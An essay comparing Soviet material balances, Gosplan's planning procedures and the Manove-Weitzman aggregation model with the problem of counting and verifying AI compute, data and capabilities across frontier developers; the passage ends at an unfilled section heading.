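# Soviet material balances, OGAS and the problem of adding up AI compute, data and capability across developers

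## Background: Soviet planning agencies and the AI resources to be counted

From 1928 until 1991 the Soviet Union ran its economy by national plan. State agencies decided how much coal, steel or cloth the country should produce each year and which factories should receive it. The central agency was Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. Its staff drew up a material balance for each important product, which was a table comparing all the product's sources with all its uses, measured in tons, metres or pieces. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov later proposed a national computer network called OGAS to take over much of this work, but in 1970 the leadership refused to back it fully.

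Artificial intelligence now also has a bookkeeping problem. Frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments want to know how many of these chips exist, who has them and what work runs on them, but each company keeps its own figures in the units that suit it.

### Who planned, supplied and counted

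The Communist Party leadership set the priorities. The Council of Ministers, the top government body, turned them into decrees, and Gosplan turned the decrees into numerical targets. For defence, according to the CIA's *Soviet Military-Economic Planning*, the leaders asked Gosplan whether the economy could support what the General Staff wanted, decided how much priority to give the military, and then relied on Gosplan to convert a general directive into production obligations for industry.

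Gosplan stood above the industrial ministries, each of which ran a branch such as coal or chemicals. The ministries oversaw the enterprises, meaning the individual factories and mines. Gosplan made plans for the ministries and planned directly for only a few large enterprises, as the economist Paul Gregory notes in the encyclopedia entry *Gosplan*. Factory managers knew their own machines, stocks and workers, but the ministries relied on what the factories reported, and Gosplan relied mostly on the ministries' reports.

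Planners had some ways to check these reports. Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning* (1982) draws on almost 14 years in a research institute under Gosplan. Ministries and Gosplan kept norms, standard figures for how much material a unit of output should take, and could use them to redo an enterprise's calculations from the beginning. Gregory, in the companion entry *Bureaucracy, Economic*, credits the state committees for standards, labour and technology with giving Gosplan its own data for judging the ministries' requests. But Kushnirsky reports that Gosplan approved norms for materials by taking what enterprises had actually used the year before and subtracting an obligatory cut. If so, the norms were based largely on figures from the enterprises they were meant to check.

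Gosplan gave each ministry a general limit, such as a tonnage of rolled steel, and Gossnab, the State Committee for Material-Technical Supply, divided that limit among particular products. Gossnab also ran the warehouses that supplied the ministries. But according to Gregory, only half of rationed goods by value passed through it by the late 1970s.

Separate agencies handled money. The Ministry of Finance taxed enterprises' profits and monitored their use of credit, and Gosbank, the state bank, recorded their payments. Both dealt with enterprises directly, so they could learn about a factory without going through the ministry that supervised it. The Finance Ministry could also give an independent opinion on whether an economic plan matched party policy, a right that Gosplan lacked.

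The Central Statistical Administration was responsible for making everyone's figures comparable. Grossman (1960) explains in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System* that its main tool was the standard reporting form. All but the smallest industrial enterprises reported continuously, using the same forms and instructions, and stated output in units of the product itself. Comprehensive monthly reports were due within 15 days of the end of the month. The Administration banned other officials from demanding reports of their own design, known as wild reports, but had persistent trouble enforcing the ban. Common definitions were also slow to develop. As late as 1938, the industry and labour sections of the statistical office had different figures for the number of workers in large-scale industry, even though they belonged to a single office with the power to dictate the forms.

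Kushnirsky observes that no ministry made only the goods of its own industry. The coal industry had its own power stations and machine shops, and even prison camps and the Academy of Sciences produced goods under the plan. A Gosplan department responsible for one product therefore had to collect figures on it from the other departments as well.

### Chips, data and capabilities

AI chips are likewise one product spread over many organisations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as three technical inputs to AI, along with the people who use them. Compute, short for computing power, comes from AI chips, many of them descended from graphics processors. The chips are housed by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling.

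Large cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, own most of the chips. When one of them also owns a frontier developer, as Google owns Google DeepMind, it decides internally how much computing the developer gets. Other developers, such as Anthropic, rent much of theirs. Data & Society (2026) treats AI firms as tenants of the data centres and notes that the chips also serve as collateral for the centres' loans. So a single chip can appear in its maker's sales, its owner's assets, a lender's security and a developer's rental bill, and adding up these records without matching them would count it four times. The chips' location is clearer. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the majority of the world's AI compute in the United States, with American companies dominating the cloud market.

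Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. In training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers as it processes a large body of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference or deployment. The same chip can often do either, so counting chips is not enough to determine how much training goes on.

Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second, and a training run's total in FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them running at peak for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak, a plausible rate for a real training run, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^25. An outsider who knows only the number of chips would have to guess the duration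 and the percentage of peak, and could get the total wrong by a large factor.

Chip models also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) also works through accelerators, server cabinets, floor tiles, square feet and kilowatts, and warns that its values will probably be out of date by publication. Different organizations record different units. An electricity supplier can state the kilowatts a site draws but may not know how many FLOP the site performs, and a conversion rate based on last year's chips will mislead when applied to this year's.

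Training data and capabilities are even harder to add up. Developers often count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But two developers can train on the same web pages without either having less, and one developer can train on the same pages several times. Capabilities are measured with tests, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks, and it is hard to say what the sum of two companies' scores would measure.

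This is why most proposals start with chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters are hard to hide, that an owner can physically keep others away from a chip, and that a handful of firms control key steps of production. They also hold that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, which seems optimistic once several companies are involved. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country at the time had data on its national AI compute capacity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises two further difficulties. AI chips may share a building with ordinary computing or sit in sensitive military facilities. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires, so an account would have to include smaller and smaller quantities over time.

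According to Grossman, Soviet textbooks routinely claimed that capitalist countries could not expect complete and truthful economic statistics, because private firms are secretive and no central authority controls how the data are produced. The claim was self-serving, but the description fits the AI industry fairly well. Can figures that rival companies keep in different units and under different definitions be combined into one consistent account?

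### Counting, checking and allocating

The answer depends on whether the account is for counting, checking or allocating resources. Counting means recording how much of a resource there is and where, as when a cloud company reports that it has 20,000 chips at a certain site. Checking means comparing such a report with evidence that the reporting party does not control. Under US rules of January 2026, for instance, chipmakers must submit chips to an outside laboratory, which confirms that they perform no better than reported. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists this among several chip rules that attracted almost no attention. Allocating means deciding who gets the resource. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, for example, pools Europe's publicly owned supercomputers and, since a 2024 amendment, has offered part of their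 capacity to European users for AI training, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes.

Gosplan did all three at once, though never alone. Its departments compiled the figures, recalculated them from norms, supervised how well ministries met their targets, and set limits on materials. Kushnirsky, who watched Gosplan for years, concluded that the planners' real power lay in distributing resources. Towards the end of each planning round, ministers and the heads of the republics' planning committees came day after day with diagrams and tables to argue for more, and Gosplan held back a reserve for these requests. Officials could even use population forecasts to seek more resources. For the 1976–1980 five-year plan, the Ukrainian planning committee forecast a larger Ukrainian population than Gosplan did, and a larger population meant a larger consumption fund for the republic.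 The final figure was close to Gosplan's.

The Soviet government kept its statistical office apart from Gosplan in the 1920s, merged it into Gosplan in 1930, and separated it again in August 1948. Grossman sees a dilemma behind these changes. Statisticians had to work closely with planners so that both used the same categories, but they also needed some distance to supervise the planners' performance. Grossman cites the economist Ely Devons, who had watched Britain's wartime Ministry of Aircraft Production try to keep its statistics separate from policy. In Devons's account, planners either ignored the statisticians and made unrealistic plans or hired their own fact-finders. Neither case is very close to AI, where no ministry directs the companies, but both give some reason to doubt that an office which only counts will stay useful, or stay out of decisions, for long.

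Most AI proposals cover one or two of the tasks. The OECD blueprint is mainly about counting, so that governments can plan what to build. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) deals with allocation, and argues that data centres should not treat all computing work as equally necessary where electricity or water is short. Sastry and colleagues divide the field differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility includes counting, through company reports and an international chip registry, and some checking, through monitoring of what runs on the chips. Enforcement goes beyond checking to include physical limits on how many chips can be connected. The co-authors differ widely on which of these measures would be desirable.

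Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, comes much closer to Gosplan's full range of functions. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train models would publish the size of their training runs and have to show that they run the code they claim to. All companies would work under a common compute ceiling, and smaller powers would receive a share of compute for joining.

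### Comparisons with central planning

Writers on AI have mostly cited the Soviet Union as a warning about innovation. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, published by the IMF, Frey (2025) argues that concentrating AI in few hands could stifle it, as central direction stifled Soviet computing. The article also discusses Friedrich Hayek's point, directly relevant to resource accounts, that the main difficulty of central planning lay in gathering local knowledge, more than in processing data. There is also a debate about using computers to plan economies. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) traces it through Project Cybersyn in Allende's Chile, which tried to combine near-real-time factory reports with human decisions. The paper argues that a computational planner is an institution with incentives and power as well as a calculation.

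Others make milder comparisons. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a possible government-backed "Compute Reserve" that would raise or lower the amount of compute on the market, as a central bank does with money. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's registrations and inspections to the American rules for addictive medicines.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) seems to be the closest anyone has come to a comparison with Gosplan. It called a chip-export rule from the last days of the Biden administration "a centrally planned global computing economy". The rule let chips flow fairly freely to 18 allies and put about 150 other countries under limits. An American cloud company with general authorisation could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States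 and those allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one of the other countries. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that entities in these other countries could import up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent without a licence, and that the Commerce Department has since ruled out bringing the rule back. Brookings predicted that the rule would lead to artificial scarcity, higher prices and a circle of favoured companies with close ties to their regulators.

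The term "centrally planned" only partly fits the export rule. The rule rationed chips by destination but let companies decide how many to make, what to charge and what to run on them, decisions that Soviet agencies would have wanted to make. The narrower comparison, between Gosplan's balances and an account of AI chips, is an inference from two separate literatures. But the rule's 25 percent cap makes such an account hard to avoid, because the cap is a share of the total computing power of a company and all its parents and subsidiaries. Applying it requires converting chips of different generations into one unit and deciding which company each chip belongs to.

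## What a material balance was and how Gosplan drew one up

A material balance was a forecast, usually for the coming year, in which one product's sources had to equal its uses:

opening stocks + production + imports = use in production + investment + consumption + exports + closing stocks

"Use in production" covers steel that becomes part of a tractor or a saucepan, and "investment" covers steel that goes into new factories, railways and housing. For a past year the two sides are equal by definition if everyone has counted properly, because every ton either went to a user, left the country or stayed in a warehouse. For a coming year they can easily differ, because one group of officials plans steel output and many others plan its use. Grossman (2018), in *Material Balances*, suggests "sources-and-uses account" as a more exact name than the literal translation from Russian, and notes that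 planners and managers all over the world keep similar accounts.

Here is a balance for steel with invented figures, in millions of tons:

| | First draft | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stocks | 10 | 10 |
| Production | 100 | 100 |
| Imports | 5 | 6 |
| Total sources | 115 | 116 |
| Use in production | 80 | 78 |
| Investment | 20 | 19 |
| Consumption | 2 | 2 |
| Exports | 6 | 6 |
| Closing stocks | 12 | 11 |
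| Total uses | 120 | 116 |
| Gap | 5 | 0 |

The first draft is 5 million tons of steel short. To close the gap, the planners import an extra million tons, plan to end the year with a million tons less in stock, and take a million tons away from housing construction. They cover the other 2 million by instructing engineering factories to make the same machines with 2.5 percent less steel. The corrected table balances, but only by assuming that the factories will achieve this saving.

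The real form was longer. Yu. I. Koldomasov, deputy head of the Gosplan department that handled balances, explained it to foreign planners in Moscow in a paper in Kurski, Efimov and colleagues' *Reports Submitted to the United Nations Inter-Regional Seminar on Planning Techniques* (1964). The form put last year's figures beside the planned ones, separated suppliers' stocks from users' stocks, and had lines for the state's reserves and for an undivided reserve that planners had not yet promised to anyone. Susan Linz's encyclopedia entry *Material Balances* uses a shorter equation without separate terms for investment and closing stocks. This is easier to read but leaves out two lines that planners could adjust when the totals did not match.

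### The yearly round

Gosplan drew up new balances every year. According to Kushnirsky, the work in the 1970s began in the first quarter with control figures for the following year, which were provisional output targets and limits on employment, wages and other resources. Planners had to work these out while still doing the accounts for the year before, so the figures were rough.

Gosplan, which had about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, supplied most product targets. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found that the Politburo of the 1930s mostly dealt with large totals, such as the output of heavy industry, grain collections and rail freight, though it also set the investment budget and divided it up.

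Ministries then divided the control figures among their enterprises. Each enterprise worked out in detail its output and the materials it would need, and usually asked for a lower target and more materials. An enterprise that wanted to depart from its control figures had to persuade its ministry, which then had to persuade Gosplan.

Without waiting for the answers, Gosplan's own departments drafted the balances during the second and third quarters. They used norms, or input coefficients, for the amount of material needed per unit of output. For example, the electricity department collected planned outputs from all the industrial departments, multiplied each by the electricity norm for that product, and added up the results. For consumer goods, planners started from what the shops had received the previous year. For building materials, Koldomasov explains, they used a hybrid norm of tons of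 cement or metal per million roubles of construction work.

When the requests came up through the ministries, Gosplan checked them against these calculations and adjusted them to fit the planned volumes of production and construction. The resulting draft showed a shortage or a surplus. One summary department coordinated the balances for materials, and another coordinated those for equipment. After the ministers had appealed for more, the draft plan went to the party and government for approval.

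Allocation orders came last, and each ministry divided its share of a product among its plants. According to the CIA's *A Survey of Economic Planning in the USSR* (1957), a ministry could allow one plant more material per unit of output and another less, as long as it stayed within its total.

Kushnirsky calls the process "one-and-a-half iterations". Figures went down to the enterprises, came back up, and went down again as orders. Gosplan made its biggest changes after the enterprises had sent in their figures, so a factory could receive a target very different from the one it had planned for, and the process ended before it could report what the new target would require.

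Even this description is probably too tidy, at least for the 1930s. Markevich and Gregory read the files of the government and the industrial ministries and found them "muddled, complicated, and confusing". Each year's instructions for preparing the plan set off new bargaining over the procedure itself. The heavy industry ministry's timetable had 13 phases for the 1934 plan and 19 for the 1939 plan. Officials used "plan", "limits" and "control figures" more or less interchangeably. The government never formally approved a ministry's plan for its main physical outputs, so the ministry worked from drafts. Still, the files support the general outline in earlier Western research, including the 1959 study of supply planning that the economist Herbert Levine wrote for the US Congress.

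### How many products had a balance

The number of balances varied widely, partly because officials kept changing what counted as one product. Around the time of Stalin's death in 1953, there were more than 1,600 "funded" commodities, goods for which the Council of Ministers itself fixed the permitted uses and quantities. The CIA reports that the list then became shorter, in part because officials broadened the definitions. Combining three grades of steel into one entry, for example, would shorten the list by two entries without reducing the amount of steel it covered.

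Koldomasov puts the number of balances for the draft plan in 1964 at about 750. In 1973 Gosplan balanced 1,943 items, which made up around 70 percent of industrial production. Kushnirsky counts more than 2,000 balances for the 1981 annual plan, but only some 400 for the five-year plan that began the same year. Each republic's planning committee drew up fewer than a hundred.

Gosplan had no balance for many products. The production plan for 1981 listed 4,000 items, and even if each balance had covered exactly one item, nearly half the items would have had none. Kushnirsky estimates that Gosplan made direct calculations in physical units for about 40 percent of all products. It planned the wider range only by value, so a ministry could have a rouble total for a class of goods before anyone had decided which goods to include.

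Linz divides products into three classes by priority, with funded commodities at the top and goods planned lower down the hierarchy at the bottom. The CIA's analysts thought this selectiveness made the system workable, because the leaders cared most about a few industries, and planners could control the goods those industries needed and leave managers to arrange the rest. This seems right but incomplete, since a tractor factory with its full allocation of steel could still stand idle because it lacked a minor part that no balance covered.

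### How planners closed a gap

The CIA survey gives the clearest list of remedies. Planners could raise the output target for the scarce product, import more of it, draw on stocks or state reserves, or give users less. Which of these they could use depended on the length of the plan. Stocks were little help over five years, because they had to grow along with the economy, but within a single year planners could run them down and deal with the consequences later.

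Raising steel output to cover a shortage required more coal, ore and electricity, each of which had its own balance that planners might have completed the week before. More coal required more mining machinery, which contains steel. Kushnirsky observes that a product appears once as an output and many times as an input, so a correction to one balance can spread through many industries. Gosplan staff did thousands of these calculations by hand. A 1959 article by John Michael Montias examined how such chains of corrections might converge, but planners with a deadline had good reason not to start one. Levine's study found that they preferred remedies that mostly affected only one balance.

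Tightening the norms was the most convenient of these. In the steel example, cutting the norm by 2.5 percent frees 2 million tons without changing any output target, so no other balance has to change. According to the CIA, planners set norms for materials by averaging the results of a selected group of the most efficient plants, and expected the others to catch up. For machinery they used "maximum norms", which could come from an engineer's estimate of output under ideal conditions or from the best results existing plants had achieved at peak periods.

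Some of this pressure probably reduced waste. But according to Koldomasov, the norms excluded production waste and material lost in testing, packing, transport and storage. Unless planners allowed for these losses somewhere else, a factory that needed 100 tons of steel and lost 4 of them would appear in the balance as needing 96. During the year, its order for the other 4 tons would go unfilled.

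State reserves helped with such failures. The CIA considered large reserves essential to the system, because planners kept each plant's own stocks so low that a late train or a breakdown at a supplier could stop production. A plant that received emergency supplies from the reserves had to replace them, so drawing on reserves moved a shortage into the next year unless output had grown enough by then to cover it.

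Any remaining gap fell on low-priority users. Coal, metals, oil, electricity, defence and a few branches of engineering came first, and the rest of the economy shared what was left. Consumers usually came last, as Linz also notes. Gosplan's staff called the quantity they had agreed to supply "satisfied" demand, and it was usually less than users had asked for. Once the planners entered satisfied demand in the table, the balance closed and the unmet part of the request no longer appeared. Old balances are therefore misleading evidence of what the economy needed.

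Accounts differ on how much the finished balances determined what happened. The economist Eugene Zaleski compared Soviet plans with their results for the years up to 1952 and concluded that the economy was not really planned. As Markevich and Gregory summarise his argument, officials adopted a plan and then allocated resources case by case. Kushnirsky complains that Western analysts and Soviet academics underrated the balances, which in his experience had a large effect on the output plans of many industries. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Zaleski studied results under Stalin, while Kushnirsky watched officials prepare plans in the 1970s, and a balance can shape a plan that later goes wrong.

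### Money budgets and input-output tables

Unlike a material balance, a budget in roubles allowed planners to add steel to shoes. But a factory with enough roubles could not be sure of getting steel. It also needed an allocation for any funded commodity, and money could not buy steel that did not exist. Prices did little to correct shortages. In a market, a scarce good becomes more expensive, so some buyers go without and some producers make more. In the Soviet Union, the CIA analysts write, stronger demand for a consumer good was more likely to lengthen the queue than to raise the price.

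The preference for physical units had ideological as well as practical origins. In the early 1920s leading Bolshevik economists expected money to disappear from the state's part of the economy. According to the chapter *The Soviet Economy and Economic Laws*, this idea led to the later emphasis on physical planning and to engineers replacing economists in preparing plans. Money never disappeared, though, and besides the rouble-based norms for construction, Gosplan kept a balance of equipment in roubles because there were too many kinds of machine to add up in any other way.

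The other alternative was the input-output table, a method associated with the economist Wassily Leontief, although Soviet economists of the 1920s had built cruder models along the same lines. A material balance deals with one product at a time. An input-output table contains the input coefficients between all the branches of the economy and calculates all their outputs together. In matrix form, with X for the list of total outputs, A for the table of coefficients and Y for what final users receive:

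X = AX + Y, and therefore X = (I − A)⁻¹Y

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In an invented economy with only two products, a ton of steel requires 0.8 tons of coal, a ton of coal requires 0.05 tons of steel, and final users want 91 million tons of steel and 100 million tons of coal. Only outputs of 100 million tons of steel and 180 million tons of coal meet these needs exactly, with mines using 9 million tons of the steel and steelworks using 80 million tons of the coal. If final users then want 4.8 million tons more steel, solving the equations shows directly that steel output must rise by 5 million tons and coal output by 4 million. With separate balances, planners would have had to follow the change back and forth between the two tables.

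The Central Statistical Administration compiled tables of this kind for 1959, 1966 and 1972. S. S. Shatalin, who headed the input-output department of Gosplan's research institute, described the 1959 table in another of the papers that Kurski and colleagues presented in Moscow. The table drew on a survey of a fifth of establishments, and about 500 of its coefficients accounted for more than 90 percent of all materials used, so only the large coefficients had to be accurate. Shatalin recommended the method for long-range plans, for the early outline of an annual plan, and for a final check that a plan was consistent.

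In practice Gosplan made little use of input-output models. Its research institutes ran them every year, including one with about 260 products in physical units, and submitted the results. The planning departments analysed the results but usually did nothing more with them. In 1972 and 1973 Gosplan tried to involve the ministries, asking each to supply coefficients for a 15-year plan. The ministries' institutes took the output their ministry hoped for, worked out the inputs it would request, and divided the inputs by the output. When Gosplan changed the output target, the coefficients no longer applied and the institutes would have had to start again. Kushnirsky writes that Gosplan regarded the project as largely a failure, and that Americans ended up using the Soviet tables more than Soviet planners did.

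Kushnirsky gives better reasons than conservatism, though that may have played some part. Input-output calculations start from what final users want and work back to the outputs. Soviet planners first decided how much could be produced and then how much of each request to satisfy. They found final demand harder to estimate than output, so a model that started from final demand was of limited use to them.

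Kushnirsky's other reason is that a balance depends on double entry, with the figures for sources and uses coming from different information. If the steel ministry reports 100 million tons and the users' needs add up to 105, the planners learn that something is wrong. An input-output model calculates outputs from demand within a single set of equations, so its two sides always agree and can't reveal such an error. This is a good argument, though Gosplan's practice weakened it, since its norms relied heavily on what enterprises had reported using before. Presumably the same would apply to an account of AI chips, where comparing sales with installations can reveal an error only if the installation figure is not copied from the sales figure.

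### What the balances achieved and what they left out

Soviet planners first used balances in the electrification plan of 1920, for electricity, fuel, equipment and building materials. A. D. Kurski's paper for the Moscow seminar presents the plan as a triumph. The plan called for 1.5 million kilowatts of new power stations, and the country built 4.3 million. Steel output in 1935 was 12.5 million tons against a target of 6.5 million, and coal output was about 107 million tons against 62 million. These official figures are better evidence of growth than of good balancing. Coal beat its target by about 70 percent, steel by over 90 and peat by only 13, so the economy did not end up with the proportions the balances were supposed to secure.

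The growth was real enough to impress foreign economists. Erlich (1967), in *Development Strategy and Planning*, lists a "remarkably high" rate of growth among the hallmarks of the period that began with the first five-year plan, along with centralised planning and the forced collectivisation of farms. It is hard to say how much of this growth the balances explain. The CIA survey mentions added labour as another cause. When output per worker grew more slowly than planned, the leaders made up for it by bringing more people into industry than they had intended.

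The balances let a government push a few products ahead of everything else and see roughly what this would take. Governments want the same thing in a war, and the CIA analysts, who had no reason to flatter the Soviet Union, compared the system to American practice in the Second World War, when the US government needed definite numbers of ships, tanks and aircraft and allocated vital materials directly. *The Soviet Economy and Economic Laws* calls the planners' accounting workable and in many ways ingenious, but adds that the planners remained unaware of "the deeper problem of rational allocation of resources".

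Part of that problem is that a balance leaves out cost, so it treats a ton of steel from an old, wasteful mill the same as a ton from a modern one. It can show that there is enough steel for both a bridge and a factory, but not which is the better use of it. The Soviet Union kept inefficient plants running beside new ones, and the balances would not have shown planners any reason to stop.

The balance also left out quality and assortment, the mix of particular types and sizes. Even coal came in different grades, which Gosplan specified after the Council of Ministers had approved totals for the country and the main coalfields. The problem was worse for rolled metal, and Kushnirsky says planners had discussed the defects of its balances for many years. A factory entitled to 500 tons of sheet might receive 500 tons in the wrong thickness. The balance would still be correct, but the factory would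 use more metal than planned, make a worse product, or both.

Timing caused similar trouble. Koldomasov advised planners to break annual balances into half-years or even quarters where necessary, but within each period a delivery on the last day still counted the same as one on the first. In Linz's example, a tyre plant misses its monthly quota, so the makers of cars, trucks, tractors and bicycles miss theirs. Delivering the tyres in December does not recover the months of production those makers have lost.

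## How repeated correction works, and what weights do to it

When Gosplan's staff raised one target to close a gap, they opened smaller gaps in other balances, which they seldom had time to close. Economists have worked out what would have happened if the planners had kept correcting. *Aggregation for Material Balances* (Manove and Weitzman, 1978) sets out the usual model and adds a new result about how to prepare the first draft.

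### The rule for each round

The model starts from the same equation as an input-output table:

X* = AX* + D

A is again the table of input coefficients. D replaces Y as the list of what final users should receive, and X* is the list of outputs that would supply exactly D.

Planners who knew the whole of A could solve for X* at once. Manove and Weitzman assume that they can't, because a table detailed enough to be useful would cover hundreds of thousands of items. Instead the planners issue control figures, X(0), as a first guess, and the sectors correct it in rounds:

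X(t) = AX(t − 1) + D

Here t is the number of the round. Each new target equals the total demand that the previous targets would have created. A steelworks takes its target, works out how much coal, ore and electricity it needs, and sends orders to the suppliers. The mines add up their orders and what final users want, and the total is their next target. The steelworks only has to know its own input needs, which are one column of A, and the mines only have to know what others have ordered from them. Nobody has to combine the columns, and the central planners have nothing more to do after issuing the control figures.

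Subtracting the first equation from the second removes D and leaves the error:

X(t) − X* = A(X(t − 1) − X*), and therefore X(t) − X* = Aᵗ(X(0) − X*)

Each round multiplies the error by A. In a productive economy, one with something left for final users after replacing the inputs it used, Aᵗ and the error both shrink towards zero, whatever the first guess was. Roughly speaking, a 100-rouble mistake in the steel target leads to mistakes totalling less than 100 roubles in the coal and ore targets, because the inputs cost less than the steel.

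### An example with two products

Take an invented economy that makes only fuel (x₁) and metal (x₂), in millions of tons. A ton of metal requires 0.3 tons of fuel, and a ton of fuel requires 0.4 tons of metal. Final users want 50 of fuel and 100 of metal:

x₁ = 0.3·x₂ + 50

x₂ = 0.4·x₁ + 100

Suppose the planners begin with targets of 50 and 100, as if production itself used nothing. The metalworks, with a target of 100, order 30 of fuel, so the fuel target rises to 80. The fuel producers, with a target of 50, order 20 of metal, so the metal target rises to 120. These higher targets lead to new orders, and so on:

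| Round | Fuel target | Metal target | Fuel left for final users | Metal left for final users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 44 | 88 |
| 2 | 86 | 132 | 46.4 | 97.6 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 134.4 | 49.3 | 98.6 |
| Exact solution | 90.9 | 136.4 | 50 | 100 |

Every two rounds reduce the error to 12 percent of what it was, because 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If a ton of metal required 3 tons of fuel instead of 0.3, the product would be 1.2 and the errors would grow. No plan could sustain that economy, because it would use 1.2 tons of fuel to make the metal needed for each ton of fuel it produced.

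Stopping after one round leaves both targets 12 percent too low. If the factories meet these targets exactly, they use 36 of fuel and 32 of metal, leaving 44 and 88 for final users, also 12 percent less than planned. If the planners gave final users their full 50 of fuel, the metalworks would get only 30 and could make only 100 of metal instead of the planned 120.

A better first guess makes a large difference. With control figures of 88 and 132, perhaps taken from last year's output, one round gives 89.6 and 135.2, both within 1.5 percent of the solution. Soviet planners often started this way. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Soviet archives, mentions the practice of planning "from the achieved level", taking the previous result and adding an arbitrary increment. Economists usually criticise this habit for discouraging factories from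 doing too well, but it probably also explains how Gosplan managed with so few rounds.

### Choosing the weights

Central planners cannot handle every type and grade of product separately, so they add products together. They decide which products to group, then multiply the quantity of each product by a number, called an aggregation weight, so that unlike things can be added. Manove and Weitzman use the example of combining oil and coal into "fuel", where the weights could reflect volume, tonnage, heat content, production cost or market value.

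The right weights depend on what the total is for. A ton of oil gives about 1.4 times as much heat as a ton of coal. So 100 tons of each add up to 200 tons of freight for a railway, but give a power station as much heat as about 240 tons of coal. The H100-equivalent is also a weight, and it works better for adding up computing speed than electricity use.

Manove and Weitzman had a particular purpose in mind, which was to make the rounds of correction converge faster. Finding good rules for grouping products proved too hard, so they solved the extreme case in which planners add up the whole economy into one number. The planners weight and add the control figures, do the same for final demand, and check whether the two totals are consistent with a single economy-wide input coefficient, a:

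total output = a × total output + total final demand

If they are not, the planners can multiply all the control figures by the same factor until they are. Manove and Weitzman call this macrobalance. The detailed balances will still be wrong, but this step removes some of the error before any sector sends an order.

In the fuel and metal economy, the best weights are about 1.15 for fuel and 1 for metal, and a is about 0.35. Fuel has the higher weight because a one-ton error in its target causes a 0.4-ton error in the next metal target, while a one-ton error in metal causes only a 0.3-ton error in fuel. With these weights, final demand comes to about 158 and total output should be about 241. The first draft of 50 and 100 also has a weighted total of only 158, so the planners multiply both targets by 1.53 and get 76.5 and 153. Fuel is now too low and metal too high, but the two errors add up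 to 31 million tons instead of 77. Scaling therefore reduces the error nearly as much as one round of ordinary correction, which would have brought it down to 27.

The theorem gives the best weights for any economy of the kind they study. In mathematical terms, a should be the dominant characteristic root of A, written α, and the weights should be the row of numbers w that satisfies

αw = wA

Any error in the control figures can be split into parts that fade at different speeds. The slowest part shrinks by the factor α each round, and w measures how much each product's error adds to it. Balancing the first draft with these weights makes those contributions cancel, so only the faster-fading parts remain. From some round onwards, every product's target is then closer to the solution than it would be if the first draft hadn't been balanced this way. The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds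 this takes. A two-product economy doesn't show the extra speed, because its error has two parts that fade equally fast.

The same weights serve as prices in John von Neumann's model of an economy that grows as fast as possible with all its sectors in proportion. Manove and Weitzman found this surprising, because checking a plan for consistency seems to have little to do with growth. The connection is α, which determines both how slowly the errors fade and the highest possible growth rate, (1/α) − 1.

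These weights differ from ordinary prices, which roughly reflect the labour and other resources that go into a product. Manove and Weitzman calculated them from the Soviet input-output table for 1966, combined into 19 sectors. They left out each sector's use of its own products, assuming that a sector settles its internal orders many times between rounds. Metals had the highest weight per rouble at 1.643, followed by transport machinery at 1.620 and construction at 1.522. Textiles had 0.550 and agriculture 0.358. Planners preparing a first draft should therefore have worried as much about one rouble of imbalance in metals as about 4.6 roubles in agriculture. Manove and Weitzman's explanation is that some products pass through several stages in different sectors, so changing their output sets off long chains of further changes.

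They then simulated the planning process 20 times. In each run they drew random control figures around the actual outputs of 1966, scaled them into macrobalance, and applied the correction rule. They did this with producer prices as weights and again with the best weights. The table gives the average imbalance that remained, where 100 is the starting imbalance with producer prices:

| Rounds of correction | Producer prices as weights | Best weights |
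|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Manove and Weitzman call the improvement dramatic, and proportionally it is. After four rounds, the better weights leave only about a sixth as much imbalance as the other set, but less than half a percent of the original imbalance remains with either. After one round, when better weights would have mattered most, the two sets do equally well. Kushnirsky counted only "one-and-a-half iterations" in a real planning year, so better weights would probably have done little for Gosplan unless it had also found time for more rounds. The simulation does suggest that even one full round helps a lot, because it removes 78 percent of the imbalance.

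Manove and Weitzman also raise the obvious objection that calculating the best weights requires A, and planners who had A could calculate the right outputs and skip the rounds. They reply that approximate weights would do. Planners could start from existing prices, work out the cost of the materials in a unit of each product, raise all these costs by the same percentage, and treat the results as new prices. Repeating this leads to the best weights, and one or two repetitions in each production period might be enough to keep the weights reasonable. When Manove and Weitzman gave the weights random errors of up to 10 percent, the imbalance after three rounds was 41 percent of the figure for producer prices, compared with 40 percent for the exact weights. By the seventh round it was 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for the exact weights, but that difference would hardly have mattered to planners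 by then.

### Where the model departs from Soviet practice

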